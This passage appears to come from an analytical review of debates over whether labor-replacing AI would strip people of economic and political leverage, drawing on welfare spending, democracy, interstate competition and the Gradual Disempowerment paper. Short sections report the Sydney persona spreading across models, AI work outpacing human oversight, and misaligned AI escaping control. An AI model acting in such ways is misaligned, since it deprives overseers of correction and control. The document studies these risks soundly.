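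Leicht finds the long rise in social spending hard to dispute. Spending kept rising even as armies became smaller and more technological, which should have made the threat of popular violence less useful. But Leicht sees no convincing structural reason for the rise to continue after full automation, and thinks leverage explains the trend better.

Leicht also doubts that AI would make today's standard of living cheap. A coal miner's standard of living in 1900 might cost very little now, but nobody sells it, because the goods on offer have changed and improved versions often cost more. If computing power is limited, its owners may have better uses for it than making things for people with little money. Leicht adds that some prices stay high because of Baumol effects, in which services such as care get more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. That last point seems weak, since full automation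 would push wages down.

Governments might cut support even when it costs very little. Leicht's example is the United States, the richest country in history, which cut its foreign aid even though the aid cost little and reportedly had large benefits. The people who lost that aid couldn't vote in American elections, so the cuts are fairly good evidence of how a rich country treats people who have no leverage over it, but poor evidence of how a democracy treats its own citizens.

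Leicht expects support to last for some time after full automation and then erode. Today most people work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help themselves. A small class of owners that no longer shares those experiences might start to see everyone else as freeloaders and gradually cut their benefits. By then people would lack the leverage to reverse the cuts, and because the decline would be slow, the warning signs might come too late. Leicht doesn't think AI is heading toward full automation, but wants governments to keep it from advancing faster than institutions can adapt.

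Drago and Laine also accept that institutions have inertia, so they differ from Leicht mostly over how much protection it gives and for how long, though neither side has an estimate in years. One reason to expect the protection to last a long time is that people who worked before full automation could still claim to have earned their pensions, although their grandchildren, who might never have held a job, could not.

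## Whether votes would still protect people, and the link to gradual disempowerment

People who had never held a job could still vote, and decades after full automation they would make up most of the electorate. If AI had made their country rich, they could vote themselves a share of the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for what AI agents do, makes a similar argument in response to fears of human disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, that governments can redistribute them to people who lose their jobs, and that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

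A reader of Drago's January essay countered that democracy depends on ordinary people being useful to the economy and the army, so a country that no longer needed them would stop being a democracy. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, develops this idea in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, arguing that the owners of capital have always depended on workers and that capable AI and humanoid robots would end that dependence. Elites would then have an incentive to undo 20th-century reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, whereas Drago and Laine treat something similar as the default.

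Elections could also continue but matter less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their voting rights while real power moves to automated systems. Each time a government bypasses human judgment, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest the next decision.

### Democracy and the need for people

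History offers some support for the idea that states gave people rights because they needed those people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the scholar Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to citizens because they relied on them for work, taxes and military service. It adds that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies about two generations later.

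The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* discusses a military version of the story, in which armored horsemen suited autocracies, gunpowder made large numbers of ordinary soldiers valuable again, and drones may now reverse that. One reader objected that pikes and guns had clearly broken cavalry's dominance by about 1500, long before democracy spread. Others thought what mattered in Athens was its well-trained infantry, or the middle- and lower-class rowers who powered its warships. Usefulness in war may have helped people win political power, but it clearly wasn't enough by itself.

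The claim that people lose their rights once a state stops needing them is conjecture, because no state has ever stopped needing its people. The oil discoveries that Masi and Ricciuti studied did not harm established democracies, but those countries still depended on their workers.

Readers of the essay also argued over whether robots could replace popular consent. One claimed that no number of robots could protect a country's mines from a truly hostile population unless the rulers were willing to kill or displace nearly everyone. Drago and Laine think drones could make an uprising hopeless, but if this reader is right, that depends on how much killing the rulers would accept as well as on their technology.

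Mass unemployment could damage democracy sooner and in a more familiar way. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell points out that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose after the eurozone crisis. Those three countries remained democracies. Voters would also need to win a large tax reform quickly, because taxes on employment made up about 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the UK.

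### Competition between states

Drago and Laine's main reply to people who trust institutions is that states can't freely choose how to treat their citizens, because they have to keep up with rival states. They take this model from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by Morgan MacInnes and others in International Studies Quarterly.

In the model, technology determines which kinds of society are possible. Each kind has a level of welfare for its people and a level of strength against rivals. Societies that are too weak don't survive, so a state can choose only among those strong enough. A new technology makes more kinds of society possible, but it can also raise the strength a state needs to survive.

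Here is an example with invented numbers. Before the new technology arrives, only society A is possible. The technology makes B, C and D possible as well.

| Society | Welfare | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 13 |
| D | 2 | 15 |

Suppose a society survives only if its strength is within 3 points of the strongest. Once D exists, a society needs a strength of at least 12, so A and B do not survive. C is the best option left, and people's welfare falls from 8 to 4 even though the technology made a better society than A possible. If the strongest new society had also treated people well, competition would have raised welfare. Drago and Laine think most technologies, including industrial ones, raised welfare in this way.

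They give bronze weapons, which concentrated power in a small elite, as the harmful case, and iron weapons, which spread power out again and reduced economic inequality, as the helpful one. But bronze made farmers less useful in battle rather than too expensive to look after, so the example supports Drago and Laine's claim about leverage more than the claim that competition makes welfare unaffordable.

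The result also depends heavily on how far a society can fall behind the strongest and still survive. If it could be 5 points behind, both A and B would survive and welfare could rise to 10. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that many policies are compatible with a state's survival.

Spending on citizens might put a state only slightly behind its rivals. Dorrell describes predictions that AGI will raise economic growth to 20–30% a year. Suppose two rival states would each grow 30% a year if they reinvested everything, and that spending a share of output on citizens lowers the growth rate by the same proportion. If one state always spent 2% of its output on its people and the other reinvested everything, the first state's economy would be about 4.5% smaller after 10 years and 21% smaller after 50. At 11% of output, the gap would be 23% after 10 years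 and 72% after 50. But if the state spent a fixed amount each year, equal to 2% of output at the start, the gap would never exceed 2%, because the economy would outgrow the spending.

Competition is therefore a poor reason to expect states to abandon a decent minimum income, though it could stop citizens' incomes from keeping pace with the economy. A tiny lead might still matter if the first state to develop some AI system could dominate the rest. But Drago and Laine expect gradual progress and several rival powers, which makes a small disadvantage easier for a state to survive.

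Research on past rivalries is also mixed. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) finds that after 1945, democracies with strong allies responded to military pressure by shifting public spending toward social programs. Those democracies still needed their citizens' work, so the finding may not apply under full automation. *Technological change and the international system* finds that over two centuries, states adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few of them. That supports Drago and Laine's view that rivalry would speed up the use of labor-replacing AI.

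*War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* questions whether foreign threats drive rulers to extract more from their people, since leaders try to maximize their resources with or without outside competition. In that case, peace between states would not protect citizens from their own rulers.

*The Intelligence Curse* discusses three ways that AI might free states from competitive pressure. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften the pressure, but don't expect it to end greed or rivalry. A single company or country might come to dominate the world, which they consider unlikely and very dangerous, because nobody could correct a corrupt ruler or a failed transfer of power. They like the third possibility, better coordination, the most. AI might help humanity build new institutions to steer its future deliberately, but they expect AI to replace workers before such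 institutions are ready. In an online discussion of the series, they added that perfect coordination between the US and Chinese governments might produce two oligarchies ruling everyone else. These are good reasons not to rely on coordination to end all rivalry, but keeping a cheap minimum income might need very little coordination.

### What *Gradual Disempowerment* adds

Gradual disempowerment is the argument that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI takes over the work people now do in them. Kulveit and colleagues published it in January 2025, a few months before Drago and Laine's series. They argue that these systems mostly serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without human labor and thought. They think the second reason may be more important,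 and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without human labor and thought.

US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labor. If AI takes over the labor, people lose most of the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people remain well-off but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment if AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

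"Gradual Disempowerment" describes the state much as Drago and Laine do, including the comparison with oil states, but puts more emphasis on the people inside the government. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and officials use their own judgment in applying the law. If AI did this work, that check would disappear. Politicians might still formally make decisions while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

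The largest addition Kulveit and colleagues make is about culture. They treat ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person, sometimes by helping people and sometimes by exploiting them. Until now, very harmful ideologies have been limited because they needed living people to carry them, and the communities they ruined tended to lose out to others. An ideology that AI systems could create and spread among themselves would not be limited in this way.

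They give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which then entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now slip into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Sydney spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

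Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread between the economy, the state and culture, even though a healthy state might correct a failing economy and a healthy culture might correct the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also create new problems. If a government pays everyone an income from AI profits, it replaces lost wages, but its citizens then depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them. This is a serious difficulty for the view that voting and a basic income would be enough to protect people, though it doesn't show that a democratic government would use its new leverage against its voters.

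Drago and Laine mostly fear that a few people will control obedient AI. Kulveit and colleagues think those few could lose control too. AI labor may be too fast, extensive and complex for anyone to oversee, and companies or states that insist on human oversight may fall behind those that don't. Waiting for human decisions could put them at a far greater disadvantage than paying for a cheap basic income, so competition seems to threaten human control more than human incomes. Even if each AI system did what its user asked, the economy as a whole could develop in ways nobody wanted.

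People could begin to lose control before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams are more productive but their AI distorts the values in their work, important work could drift away from human values while people still have jobs.

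Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, organize and fight back, so a smooth loss of power without major conflict is unlikely. As recent examples, Dorrell cites the striking Hollywood writers who won limits on AI in scriptwriting in 2023 and the US dockworkers who later won protection against fully automated equipment.

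These strikes show that resistance can work, but they worked because studios and ports still needed the strikers. So Jedlička's objection is strongest for the years before AI can replace most workers. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion against it.

People can also depend on AI without becoming powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and rules. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, a government that relied on AI for nearly everything could still be under human control if voters could replace its leaders and the leaders could replace its AI.

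One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* offered a simpler reason for hope, which is that people who take part in the economy care about those who don't, including their own relatives. But the same reader pointed to the many genocides and eugenics programs aimed at people whom others considered useless, often when resources weren't scarce. Compassion would also help only while people who felt it still had power, so it answers Drago and Laine's fear of elites better than the fear that nobody will be in control.

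Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) combine the two arguments in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They propose a surcharge on each sale of AI output, which companies often measure in tokens (small pieces of text). The country where customers use the AI would collect the money, so countries without AI companies could benefit too. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

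Drago and Laine rely on the resource curse, and they overstate it when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's record on child mortality and schooling makes that hard to believe. The tax would also apply only to final consumers. It could help with the transition, but Irwin and colleagues design it for a period when people are still the main consumers, not for the extreme case in which much of the economy runs without human customers.

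### Coups, propaganda and misaligned AI

Some readers thought the series focused on a slow danger when faster ones were closer. One argued that if people lose control for reasons other than misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend), the most likely causes are AI-enabled coups, propaganda and lobbying. Another argued that AI able to run the whole economy could also make weapons and would probably escape human control, so there was little point in worrying about jobs.

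Drago and Laine reply that coups and lobbying become much easier once people have lost their economic role. They grant that propaganda is a separate danger, which the series mentions only in passing, and recommend *Gradual Disempowerment* on culture. They also accept that if misaligned superintelligence killed everyone in 2027, the loss of jobs wouldn't matter, but they think somebody should prepare for the futures where that doesn't happen. They add that economic pressure may be slow, but fast AI progress could fit a lot of change into a few years.

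The reply shows that these dangers are connected, but doesn't settle which comes first. A coup might require only an automated army, with most civilians still at work. Barez, Friend and colleagues argue in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) that AI surveillance and censorship already strengthen authoritarian power, and this has happened without mass unemployment. Keeping people employed would do little to protect against either threat, so the order matters when governments decide what to do first.

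### Can people stay economically useful?

The hardest objection to the remedies comes from Drago and Laine's own premises. They want to spread technology that keeps people economically relevant. But if AI does every job better and more cheaply than people, a person using AI will usually add cost without adding much value. Readers of Drago's January essay said they could hardly think of a technology that would solve this. One suggested it would have to be an extension of the human brain that couldn't work without its owner.

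Another reader proposed building AI to follow human values in general instead of its owner's orders. Drago answered that companies would not want to buy AI that refused to help them gain power, though he said Anthropic's method of training AI on written principles might be an exception.

Drago has since co-founded Workshop Labs, which he says protects its users' privacy. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (September 2025), he discussed the privacy risks of AI training. He also discussed tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and rarely write down, as a barrier to automation.

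"The Intelligence Curse" notes that current AI learns best from huge amounts of data or in a digital environment where it can practice, and a nurse's or a salesperson's experience provides neither. AI companies that record this experience can train a replacement for these workers, but workers who keep the data and control an AI trained on it may have something to sell that a general AI system lacks.

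This could delay replacement in some jobs, but an employer might learn the same skills by recording what the worker's AI does. And as long as tacit knowledge keeps people valuable, labor-replacing AI has not fully arrived. Once it does, people could earn money from an AI they own, but as owners rather than workers. They would then depend on courts and elected governments to protect their property, and Drago and Laine doubt that such institutions can last when ordinary people are no longer needed.
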